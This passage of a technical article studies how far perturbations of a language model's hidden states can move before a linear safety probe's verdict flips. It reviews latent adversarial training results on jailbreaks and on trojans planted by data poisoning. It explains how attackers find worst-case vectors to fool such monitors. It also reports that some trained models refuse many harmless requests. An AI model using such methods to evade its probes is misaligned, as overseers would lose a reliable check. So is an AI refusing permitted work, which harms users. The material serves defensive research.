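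A few large entries can make a perturbation's relative size misleading. Suppose a hidden state has length 60 and one of its entries is 58. The other 4,095 entries have a combined length of √(60² − 58²) ≈ 15.4. A perturbation of length 6 that leaves the large entry alone is 10% of the whole vector but 39% of the rest. If the large entry is nearly the same for every message, the 39% better reflects how much of the message-specific content has changed.

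Measuring epsilon as an angle, with the length of h held constant, also removes c, and it suits the transformer's blocks, which respond mainly to direction. But a linear probe usually reads the hidden state before normalisation, so its score also depends on length. When w is nearly at right angles to h, a rotation of 5.7 degrees lowers the score by 3. When w points the same way as h, the same drop takes a rotation of 25.8 degrees, because w·h has to fall from 0.5 × 60 = 30 to 27. The L2 radius is 6 in both cases.

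An angle limit can also miss a perturbation. If w·h is 15, making the hidden state 20% shorter lowers the score by 3 and flips the verdict. This perturbation has an L2 length of 12, which is larger than that of the shortest perturbation that flips the verdict, but its angle is zero because it doesn't rotate the hidden state.

### Scaling by the spread of the data

Dividing each entry by its standard deviation turned the radius of 6 into 4.1 in the earlier example of standardised inputs. This rule treats each entry separately and ignores correlations between them. Covariance scaling takes the correlations into account by using the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states:

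δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ ≤ ε²

For a linear probe, this limit leads to a familiar quantity. The largest fall in score it allows is ε√(wᵀΣw), and wᵀΣw is the variance of w·h over the data, which is also the variance of the scores. The radius is therefore

|s − t| / (standard deviation of the scores)

If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, the radius is 3/2 = 1.5. Rotating the hidden states or rescaling them, even entry by entry, doesn't change this number. But it contains no more information than the scores do, and it depends on the messages used to estimate Σ. Adding more extreme messages to that set would widen the spread of scores and shrink a message's radius even if its hidden state stayed the same.

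Covariance scaling also allows only very small moves in directions along which the data hardly vary. That is reasonable if the perturbation represents ordinary text, but someone who writes directly to a hidden state can move it freely in those directions. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, estimating Σ requires more than 4,096 messages, because otherwise some directions show no variance and Σ has no inverse.

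Sheshadri and colleagues tried a version of this rule while training Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books. They limited the perturbation after rotating and rescaling the hidden states so that every direction had equal variance, a step known as whitening. The model forgot less but also lost less of its general ability. They also trained it through low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights), so the result can't be credited to whitening alone.

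Casper and colleagues compared a normalised distance with the plain one and found no clear difference in training results, so they pooled the two sets of runs. They tried several values of ε, which could have included a suitable one for each distance. The choice of distance still matters in a stability claim about a fixed probe, because it changes both the radius and the worst-case direction, as in the example of standardised inputs.

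### Shifts that real changes cause

Kumari and colleagues set ε from the average shift that an input attack causes at the hidden layer. For text, ε could be set from the shift that a typo causes. For the hidden state of length 60 in the earlier conversion, a wrong letter ten tokens before the closing marker caused a shift of 4.9, and changing a final question mark to a full stop caused a shift of 8.3. The radius of 6 is 1.2 times the first shift and 0.7 times the second.

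These ratios are easy to understand, and they don't depend on c, because rescaling the model multiplies the radius and the shift by the same factor. But the rule is based only on the shift's length, not its direction, so a ball of radius 4.9 includes worst-case vectors that no typo produces. Some shifts are also larger than the average, so a probe that is stable up to the average may still fail on half the typos.

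Epsilon can be compared with any natural reference distance. The radius of 6 is ten times a 1% rounding shift and about a sixth of the distance between unrelated prompts at the closing marker. The rounding shift is a lower benchmark because a probe that fails under rounding gives verdicts that can't be repeated. The distance between unrelated prompts is an upper benchmark because a change that large can replace one message with another.

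Paraphrases would be a useful benchmark between the two. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, took 100 requests with ten paraphrases each and compared hidden states at the last token, after layer 20 of 40 in Llama-2-13B-chat. The paraphrase that produced the worst response was farther from the original request than two paraphrases typically were from each other. Its distance from the original also had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the loss in response quality.

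The first result compares the distance from the original to a paraphrase with the distance between paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble the original, which may explain part of the result. The correlation doesn't have this problem, but it is modest, so a larger shift is only a weak sign of a worse response.

### Limiting the effect instead of the length

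Fu and Barez reverse the usual arrangement. They look for the longest perturbation that changes the model's loss by no more than ε:

maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

Here J(δ) is the loss when the model predicts the desired response from the perturbed hidden states. They reason that a paraphrase with the same meaning generally won't raise the loss much. Their ε is an amount of loss, so it can't be compared with the lengths in the table. Rescaling the model doesn't change which perturbations the limit allows.

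A small change in loss is only indirect evidence that the meaning is preserved. The loss measures how well the model predicts one response, and on an activation plateau it may hardly change even when a probe's score does. In the running example, we can't get a radius from this rule without running the rest of the model. The rule can only show whether the loss limit allows the worst-case vector of length 6.

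The same probe and message therefore have many radii:

| Rule | The L2 radius of 6 becomes | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed L2 limit | 6 | None |
| Fraction of own length | 10% | Length of h (60) |
| Angle at constant length | 5.7° to 25.8° when w·h is between 0 and 30 | Angle between w and h |
| Each entry divided by its standard deviation | 4.1 | Standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 |
| Covariance scaling | 1.5 | Standard deviation of the scores (2) |
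| Shift from one wrong letter | 1.2 shifts | Length of the shift (4.9) |
| Rounding | 10 shifts | Length of the shift (0.6) |
| Distance between unrelated prompts | 0.17 distances | Length of the distance (36) |
| Limit on the change in loss | Not defined by the probe alone | The rest of the model |

If all hidden states were ten times as long and the probe's weights were one tenth as large, only the figure in the first row would change.

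### Budgets for tokens, texts and layers

An ε can limit the change to each token or the combined change to a whole text. Xhonneux and colleagues limit each token separately, so ‖δⱼ‖ ≤ ε for every position j. If all n tokens move by the full ε, the changes joined into one long vector have length

√(ε² + … + ε²) = √n · ε

If each of 200 tokens can move by up to ε = 6, the combined change can have an L2 norm of about 85. A combined limit of 6 would allow each token to move by only about 0.42 if all move equally, or one token to move by 6 while the others stay still.

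The two budgets are equivalent for a probe that reads one position when the change is made directly to its input, because an attacker would spend the whole budget there. They differ when the change enters earlier. Write gⱼ for the gradient of the score with respect to token j's embedding. To first order, the radii are

- |s − t| / ‖gⱼ‖₂ if only token j may move
- |s − t| / √(‖g₁‖₂² + … + ‖gₙ‖₂²) under a combined limit
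- |s − t| / (‖g₁‖₂ + … + ‖gₙ‖₂) under a limit for each token

In the earlier six-token example, the margin is 3 and each gradient has length 8.2, so the radii are 0.37, 0.15 and 0.06. With 200 equally sensitive tokens, the last two would differ by a factor of 14.

Papers don't always specify whether a limit applies to each token separately or to the whole text. Sheshadri and colleagues treat the hidden states of a text as a table with one row per token and limit the perturbation by ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, which could apply to each row or to the whole table. Neither Assogba and colleagues nor Duddu and He specify which they mean when they describe training with limits of 6.0 and 2.0. It also matters which tokens may be perturbed. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt, not the response.

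Perturbing several layers also increases the total change. The residual stream carries each perturbation forward, so four perturbations of length 2.0 in the same direction add up to 8.0 by the last of the four layers, not counting how the blocks respond to them. A probe that is stable under a change of 2.0 at one layer may therefore not be stable under a change of 2.0 at each of four layers.

### Proof, search and sample

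The evidence for a claim such as "stable at ε = 5" can vary greatly in strength. When the probe is linear and the change is made directly to its input, the radius formula proves the claim if the radius is more than 5.

A search can only put an upper limit on the radius, since a failed search doesn't prove that the verdict is stable. Xhonneux and colleagues checked their search by removing the size limit. The attacker's loss then fell to 0 on every model, so misleading gradients weren't blocking the search. The test is useful, but it doesn't show that the search finds the best vector inside a small ball.

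The search may not reach the edge of the ball. Assogba and colleagues ran 16 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If each step changes an entry by at most 0.001, as sign-based steps do, a search that starts at the unperturbed hidden state can move each entry by at most 0.016. With 4,096 entries, the longest possible perturbation of one token is √4,096 × 0.016 ≈ 1.0, so a limit of 6.0 per token would have no effect. The eight steps of Duddu and He would reach about 0.5, compared with their limit of 2.0. A different step rule, a random starting point or a limit on the whole text would change this conclusion, so papers should report the perturbation lengths their searches reached as well as ε.

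For Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues took ten sign-based steps of 0.0001. Together, these steps can move a token embedding with 4,096 entries by up to 0.064. That is enough to reach their limit, which is 0.05 if the average embedding has length 1.

Testing a random sample of perturbations only supports claims about typical ones. If 1,000 random vectors of a given length all leave the verdict unchanged, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such vectors would flip it, because (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A much shorter vector chosen deliberately may still flip it, as in the running example. Casper and colleagues also trained models with random perturbations of the same norm as their worst-case ones, to compare the two.

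### Who or what could make the change

Some attackers can write vectors directly, for example by intercepting hidden states on their way to a server or by controlling a retrieval system that passes vectors to the model. Such an attacker need not stay within ε. If they can overwrite the probe's input, they can replace it with the hidden state of a harmless message, which might be 36 away in the running example. Stability within a radius of 6 helps only if another mechanism detects or prevents larger changes. In that case, ε should be the largest change that the mechanism lets through, and the stability claim needs a proof or a strong search.

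A worst-case radius is stricter than necessary for rounding and other noise, because the direction of the noise isn't chosen to fool the probe. A more direct test is to record real noise and count how many of the probe's verdicts it changes. If only the typical length of the noise is known, a worst-case radius longer than that still covers most of the noise, whatever its direction.

Latent adversarial training changes hidden states directly, which usually nobody could do in practice. Casper and colleagues use these perturbations as a stand-in for inputs that developers haven't foreseen, such as new jailbreaks, so that the model learns to cope with them. They say they aren't defending against an attacker with access to hidden states. Duddu and He likewise expect an attacker who types adversarial questions.

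The substitution is partly justified, because a model that behaves well at every hidden state within ε of h also behaves well on any text whose hidden states fall inside that ball, including texts nobody has tried. Many other points in the ball correspond to no text, so training the model to behave well there is unnecessary. An unforeseen jailbreak may also produce a hidden state far outside the ball, where the guarantee doesn't apply. This ε is a training setting chosen based on results with real text, not an estimate of how far a jailbreak moves a hidden state.

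### Why a larger radius can be worse

A probe that flags every message has an infinite radius but is useless. A good probe's output must change when a perturbation changes the content the probe is meant to detect.

The distance between messages limits how stable correct verdicts can be. Let A be the hidden state of a malicious message and B that of a benign one, a distance D apart, and suppose the probe classifies both correctly. Every point closer to A than its radius r_A is flagged, and every point closer to B than r_B is not. If r_A + r_B were greater than D, some point on the line between them would have to be both flagged and unflagged. So

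r_A + r_B ≤ D

Suppose a request to write a computer virus and a request to remove one are 8 apart. If the first has a radius of 6, the second can have a radius of at most 2. If the first had a radius of 10, the probe would wrongly flag the second as well.

This concern can arise in practice because messages with similar wording can have opposite labels. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote harmless requests in the same style as harmful ones, including one about how to kill a Linux process. Measuring the distance from each of these requests to its nearest harmful counterpart would be a sensible check on ε.

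Ideally, the radius would be large enough to include every paraphrase of a request and small enough to exclude requests with the opposite label. Sometimes no radius does both, because a paraphrase lies further away than a request with the opposite label. A ball is then the wrong shape for the set of harmless changes. Fu and Barez make a similar objection to ordinary latent adversarial training, which limits the length of the perturbation but doesn't keep the meaning of the request fixed.

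### What a complete claim states

A reader should be able to repeat the test and compare its ε with a realistic change. The two claims in the table give enough detail to do both. The first uses the running example, and the second is invented.

| To state | Change to the probe's input | Change to the token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Model, layer and position read | Named model, layer 31, closing marker | Named model, layer 31, closing marker |
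| Place of the change | The same hidden state | All 200 tokens of the user's message |
| Norm and coordinates | L2, before standardisation | L2 for each token, before standardisation |
| Size | 5, or 8.3% of the hidden state's length | 0.05, or 5% of the average embedding length |
| What must stay the same | The verdict at threshold t | The verdict at threshold t |
| Messages covered | One flagged message | 1,000 correctly flagged messages |
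| Evidence | Proof from the radius formula | Search with 100 steps and 10 starting points |
| Result | Radius of 6, so the verdict is stable | The search flipped 120 verdicts, so at most 88% are stable |
| Source of the change | Someone who can alter the stored hidden state | Someone who can write vectors into the prompt |

The claim also needs to include the exact versions of the model and the probe. Fine-tuning the model can move the hidden states and change how its layers respond. Retraining the probe changes w, and moving the threshold changes the margin. Each of these changes requires a new measurement, even if the probe's accuracy stays the same.

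## Training models and probes to withstand small internal changes

A linear probe's stability radius depends on the probe's weights and the position of each hidden state, and training can change either. Retraining only the probe takes less compute because the language model stays fixed and a formula gives the worst-case change without a search.

### Worst-case training of a linear probe

Write y = 1 for a malicious message and y = −1 for a benign one. Training treats a score of zero as the boundary, so ys is the message's margin, which is positive when the probe is right and negative when it is wrong. In this notation the cross-entropy loss has the same form for both classes:

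log(1 + e^(−ys))

Worst-case training computes the loss at h + δ, where δ is the most damaging vector of length up to ε. The loss rises as the margin falls, so the most damaging δ is the one that lowers the margin most. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂, whatever the message. The worst-case loss is therefore

log(1 + e^(−(ys − ε‖w‖₂)))

This is ordinary training with every margin reduced by ε‖w‖₂. In the running example, the margin is 3 and w has length 0.5. An ε of 2 reduces the margin to 2 and raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.13. An ε of 6, the message's radius, reduces the margin to zero and raises the loss to 0.69. The loss remains convex in w and b, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local optimum.

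The reduction changes how large weights affect the training loss. A margin equals ‖w‖₂ times r, the distance from the hidden state to the boundary, so the reduced margin is ‖w‖₂(r − ε). Doubling w and b does not move the boundary, but in ordinary training it lowers the loss of every correctly classified message. In worst-case training with ε = 2, doubling them lowers the loss of a correctly classified message at distance 6 from 0.13 to 0.02, but raises the loss of one at distance 1 from 0.97 to 1.31. Messages closer than ε therefore favor a smaller ‖w‖₂ or a boundary farther from them.

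Training a linear probe against worst-case changes of size ε penalizes large weights, as weight decay does, but the penalty depends on the messages. It almost vanishes for a message whose hidden state is on the correct side of the decision boundary and much farther than ε from it. Under an L∞ limit, the worst-case change reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so training tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

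Random noise is a far weaker constraint. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 6 typically moves the example's score by about 0.05, and it raises the score as often as it lowers it, so most of the effect cancels. The expected loss increases by roughly

½ p(1 − p) ε²‖w‖₂²/d

where p is the probability of malice and d the number of dimensions. For the example message this is 0.00005, while the worst-case vector of the same length raises the loss by 0.64, about 13,000 times as much. A probe trained on such noise will be almost the same as one trained without it.

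Worst-case training can reduce accuracy when the most reliable evidence is also the easiest to erase. For example, hidden states might have two entries. The first is 0.5 for every malicious message and −0.5 for every benign one. The second is 5 for 95% of malicious messages and −5 for the other 5%, with the signs reversed for benign messages. A probe trained to convergence in the ordinary way relies on the first entry and classifies every message correctly, with a radius of 0.5. Worst-case training with ε = 1 puts most of the weight on the second entry, so the probe misclassifies 5% of messages but has a radius of about 4.6 on the rest.

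A large enough ε makes the probe useless. Suppose the training set has equally many messages of each class, and the two classes' average hidden states are a distance D apart. The average margin is then at most ‖w‖₂D/2. If ε is D/2 or more, no weights can make the average reduced margin positive, and the loss is lowest when w is zero, which gives every message the same score. If D is 20, this happens once ε reaches 10.

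Retraining the probe doesn't change the model. A typo that moved the hidden state by 4.9 still does, and the new weights may respond to it more strongly than the old ones. In the earlier example of a model that stretches embedding changes by a factor of 40 along one direction, a probe whose weights avoided that direction had a radius of 6 for both the embeddings and the hidden state. If retraining raises the hidden-state radius to 8 but turns the weights into the stretched direction, the embedding radius falls to 8/40 = 0.2. To protect against small embedding changes while keeping the model frozen, one could instead reduce each margin by ε‖Jᵀw‖₂, where J is the Jacobian of the hidden state with respect to the embeddings for that message. This is only a first-order estimate, and it takes a backward pass through the model for every message.

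### Training the model itself

Let F be the layers up to the perturbed one, G the rest of the model, eᵢ the token embeddings of text i, and aᵢ the desired output. Casper and colleagues set out the two training objectives in the same form. In this notation, training on embedding perturbations solves

min over weights of Σᵢ max over ‖ηᵢ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(G(F(eᵢ + ηᵢ)), aᵢ)

and training on hidden-state perturbations, or latent adversarial training, solves

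min over weights of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(G(F(eᵢ) + δᵢ), aᵢ)

The only difference is whether the perturbation enters before or after F. One training step of each looks like this:

| | Embedding perturbation | Hidden-state perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Look up the embeddings of a prompt | Run the prompt through F |
| Find the perturbation, with the weights fixed | Adjust η within ε to raise the loss, using gradients through the whole model | Adjust δ within ε to raise the loss, using gradients through G only |
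| Update the weights, with the perturbation fixed | Lower the loss at e + η | Lower the loss at F(e) + δ |
| Preserve ordinary behaviour | Also train on ordinary text | Also train on ordinary text |

Casper et al. used perturbations that raise the loss without targeting a particular output. Xhonneux et al. and Sheshadri et al. instead used perturbations that make a specific harmful reply more likely. They then updated the weights to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely while the perturbation is in place.

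In theory, training against changes to hidden states needn't make a model more robust to changes to embeddings, or vice versa. Latent training makes G robust to larger hidden changes, which raises the hidden-state radius r_h of the model's output. The guaranteed input radius is r_h/L, where L is the most that F can stretch a change. But F receives unperturbed embeddings during latent training, so the objective doesn't stop L from growing. Embedding training does penalise amplification in F, but it covers only the hidden changes that small embedding changes can produce.

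Latent training protects a probe even less. If δ is added at the layer the probe reads, the score changes by w·δ regardless of how the model was trained. Training the model can increase that probe's radius only by moving the hidden states further from the probe's decision boundary.

### The first results on language models

In 2024 Casper and colleagues tested whether latent training protects against failures that developers haven't foreseen. They first poisoned the training data to implant trojans, which are triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in its input. They then trained further on clean data, with worst-case perturbations of the input (the token embeddings, for a language model), worst-case perturbations of a hidden layer, or random perturbations of that layer with the same norm.

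A test on ImageNet used a ResNet-50 classifier and 18 kinds of image attack that hadn't appeared in training. The measure was the area under the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, plotted over many runs. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than pixel training did. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a pasted patch, but only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features of a picture. Pixel training often made the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than before.

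The gains on text were much smaller. Latent training beat embedding training by 1.1% on human-written attacks and 1.0% on trojans, by the same measure, for a DeBERTa classifier that detects descriptions of injuries. Casper and colleagues also implanted the same eight trojans in Llama-2-7B-chat in two experiments with different datasets. Latent training removed the trojans better in one experiment, and embedding training did in the other. Some settings entrenched the trojans further, including some with random perturbations, so worst-case perturbations can't be the only cause. They didn't test jailbreaks.

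Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on embedding perturbations. They mainly compared their method with R2D2, which trains on attacks made of real tokens. Finding one perturbation took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for one R2D2 attack. This training made all five models more resistant to text attacks on average, although an attack that repeatedly rewords the request still often succeeded on Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Gemma gained no robustness when they fine-tuned it in the same way without perturbations, so the fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

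They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attack and its loss under a text attack. This is direct evidence of transfer, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only about four models, all versions of Gemma.

Some of the robustness depended on phrasing. Xhonneux and colleagues found that their models and those trained with R2D2 refused both harmful and harmless requests worded like the commands in the training data, but accepted the same requests when they were phrased as polite questions. A model trained on perturbations within the ball can therefore learn the style of its training prompts without learning to recognise harm.

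Sheshadri and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. They started with ordinary refusal training, added embedding perturbations, and then added hidden-state perturbations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the combination was the most robust on average. It needed no more passes through the model than the version without hidden-state perturbations, and over 700 times fewer than R2D2. The model trained with the combination answered 96.2% of harmless requests, compared with 94.4% for the one trained without hidden-state perturbations. The 1.8-point gap is within the combined standard error of about 3.2 points.

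For Llama-3-8B, they compare the full combination only with the original model and refusal training:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and hidden-state perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks that reword the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success of attacks that write the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of attacks that append optimised tokens | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
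| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

General knowledge scores are 2.6 points lower than with refusal training. The attack success rates may be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automatic grader counted were false positives.

Unlike Casper and colleagues, who had mixed results, they also removed trojans with latent training. They used five models that became harmful when a secret phrase appeared, and assumed that they knew roughly what the harmful behaviour looked like but not the phrase. For one model, a reward model that scores harmlessness gave −12.9 to replies with the phrase present. Preference training alone raised this to −8.7, and adding latent perturbations raised it to 2.7. MMLU scores fell by less than one point. Knowing what type of behaviour to target may explain the better results, although the trojans and training methods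 also differed.

### What one kind of perturbation misses

Later tests used more varied attacks and found larger gaps. *MIXAT* (2025) compares several defences on 40 harmful requests and counts a request as broken if any of seven tests elicits a harmful reply. One of the seven is simply making the request directly. It proposes training on a mixture in which the embedding ball is sometimes centred on a persuasive paraphrase of the request instead of the original wording:

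x̂ = x′ + δ, where x′ is a paraphrase of x and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Each training batch is equally likely to use paraphrases or the plain request. Small balls around real paraphrases can cover both the changes from one text to another and the space near each text, without needing a single large ball that might include requests with the opposite label.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests broken and the percentage answered from a set of 250 harmless requests designed to provoke needless refusals. Each harmful request counts for 2.5 percentage points.

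| Model | Training | Harmful requests broken | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 100.0% | 98.8% | 56.2% |
| | Embeddings | 67.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| | Hidden states | 97.5% | 93.2% | 55.4% |
| | Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 56.4% |
| | Mixture | 15.0% | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 90.0% | 98.0% | 60.8% |
| | Embeddings | 82.5% | 48.4% | 58.0% |
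| | Hidden states | 67.5% | 84.4% | 55.9% |
| | Paraphrases only | 70.0% | 84.4% | 60.2% |
| | Mixture | 25.0% | 40.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.7% |
| | Embeddings | 92.5% | 52.4% | 76.5% |
| | Hidden states | 75.0% | 78.8% | 72.7% |
| | Paraphrases only | 85.0% | 71.6% | 77.1% |
| | Mixture | 15.0% | 40.4% | 75.6% |

In these rows, each kind of training used alone left at least two thirds of requests broken. The mixture did far better, and also did better than alternating between paraphrases and embedding perturbations without combining them (22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama-3). It was weakest against optimised suffixes. Adding some of these suffixes to training reduced the broken share to 7.5%, 15.0% and 5.0% on the three models, but training took several times as long.

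The mixture barely lowered MMLU scores, but it also made Llama-3 and Qwen refuse about 60% of the harmless requests. *MIXAT* describes its trade-off between robustness and usefulness as the best of the methods compared. Still, that refusal rate is hard to accept for a product that has to answer innocent questions with alarming words in them.

Results also vary a lot between evaluations. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the rewording attack broke their embedding-trained Zephyr model 10% of the time and R2D2's model 40%. *MIXAT* tests the released versions of both models and reports the opposite ranking, with the same attack succeeding 42.5% of the time on the Zephyr model and 7.5% on R2D2's. Both evaluations used 40 requests from the same benchmark, though perhaps not the same 40.

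### Classifiers that read the last hidden state

Most of these experiments judge a model by its replies. The set-up closest to a probe is in He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They attached a linear classifier to the last token's hidden state and trained it to classify film reviews and other texts. They then compared several defences against attacks that append tokens to the text. For film reviews, an optimised suffix succeeded at these rates:

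| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Text attacks (R2D2) | 58% | 35% | 19% |
| Embeddings | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| Hidden states | 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Hidden states, low-rank version | 15% | 26% | 33% |

Training on hidden-state perturbations gave the lowest rate for all three models, so protection against continuous hidden changes transferred to text here. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by one to five points. This method updated every weight in the model, whereas the embedding method updated less than 1% of them through adapters, so the hidden-state method's lower rate could come from where the perturbation enters, how much of the model could change, or both. The texts kept their original wording, with a suffix added, which is a narrower test than the paraphrases in *MIXAT*.

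The low-rank version freezes the model and learns a small correction to the hidden state:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here R picks out a few directions, and W and b, which belong to the correction rather than the classifier, determine what the correction writes along them. To save more computation, He and colleagues searched for the perturbations in a copy of the model with a quarter of its MLP units removed. Together, the two changes reduced the computation per step by 29.6% on average, and the correction had about one trainable parameter for every 8,500 parameters in the model. When half the MLP units were removed instead, perturbations found in the smaller copy no longer worked on the full model, so the training gave almost no protection, and 89% of attacks on Pythia succeeded.

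Correcting only the last token left 61% of attacks on Pythia successful, compared with 26% for correcting the last 20. He and colleagues prove a bound that explains why. If earlier tokens stay perturbed, attention in the next layer can carry their changes back into the last position. Applying the correction late in the model also worked poorly. These results suggest that correcting only the late-layer hidden state a probe reads would do little to harden it.

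### Training for paraphrases

Fu and Barez used latent training to keep answers equally good when users reword a question. They trained the model while applying the loss-limited perturbation described earlier. They measured how often a judge preferred the model's response to GPT-4's, taking the worst result among ten paraphrases of each question.

The new method raised the worst-case win rate only slightly, from 1.44% with ordinary fine-tuning to 1.99% on Llama-3-8B, and from 0.01% to 1.59% on Mistral-7B. Latent training with a plain limit on length did about as well, at 2.04% and 1.38%, as did simpler methods that trained on written paraphrases, which reached 3.09% and 1.64%. A separate comparison in the same paper gives 4.98% for the new method on Llama-3-8B. The gap between that result and the earlier 1.99% is larger than the method's gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

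The plain version of latent training also lowered Llama-3's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 80.3% to 62.8%. The size of this drop is odd, because Llama-3's accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on the harder questions of ARC-Challenge, and Mistral's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell by only 1.4 points. The loss-limited method avoided the large drop on Llama-3. Since this is a single result, it isn't clear whether the drop comes from latent training in general or from one bad run.

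### How much depends on the layer and ε

Researchers have mostly chosen which layer to perturb by trial. Casper and colleagues perturbed layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2. In ResNet-50, they perturbed the last features before pooling. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than perturbing one, except in an unlearning method that already acts on a particular layer. Fu and Barez found that average results on Mistral varied little with the layer. He and colleagues found that early and middle layers worked much better than late ones, but they were choosing where to apply a correction as well as a perturbation.

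Changing the layer also requires a new ε, because hidden states differ in length between layers. Casper and colleagues' finding that latent training usually beats input training applies to latent training at the best layer. They chose that layer partly for its robustness, so a developer who picks a layer without such a search will probably see a smaller gain.

Results in *MIXAT* illustrate how difficult the tuning is. Attacks succeeded on 40% of harmful requests against the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, whose settings were already tuned. They succeeded on 67.5% against a model retrained with the public code, which is the figure in the table above. One retrained version of Zephyr stayed useful, but attacks succeeded on 97.5% of requests. Another version lowered that to 52.5%, but its MMLU score fell to 22.9%, slightly below chance on four-choice questions.

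Robustness to continuous perturbations transfers to text attacks, but unevenly. It transfers best to attacks that append tokens to prompts like those used in training, and less well to attacks that reword the prompt, unless training includes rewordings. None of these text results gives a stability radius for a separate probe.

### Refitting the probe afterwards

Any of these methods that updates the model also changes its hidden states. If training moves a message's hidden state from h to h + Δ, an old probe's score changes by w·Δ. When Δ is the same for every message, a new threshold repairs the probe. Otherwise the ranking of messages can change too, and the probe needs new weights. In an earlier example, a small amount of further training on refusals damaged existing probes more than storing the model in fewer bits did, which suggests the risk is real.

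The size of Δ can depend on how much the trained adapters are scaled, which is easy to overlook. *MIXAT* multiplies them by a factor between 0 and 1.5 to trade robustness against usefulness, and finds that factors between 0.5 and 1 balance the two well. Each factor produces different hidden states, so a probe fitted at a factor of 1 may be wrong at 0.5.

The safe order is to finish training the model and freeze its adapters, run the labelled texts through it again, and then fit w and b, with reduced margins if the probe needs a larger radius. After choosing a new threshold, developers have to measure every radius again and compare it with the new length of the hidden states. If training doubled that length, a radius that rose from 6 to 9 would have fallen from 10% to 7.5% of it.
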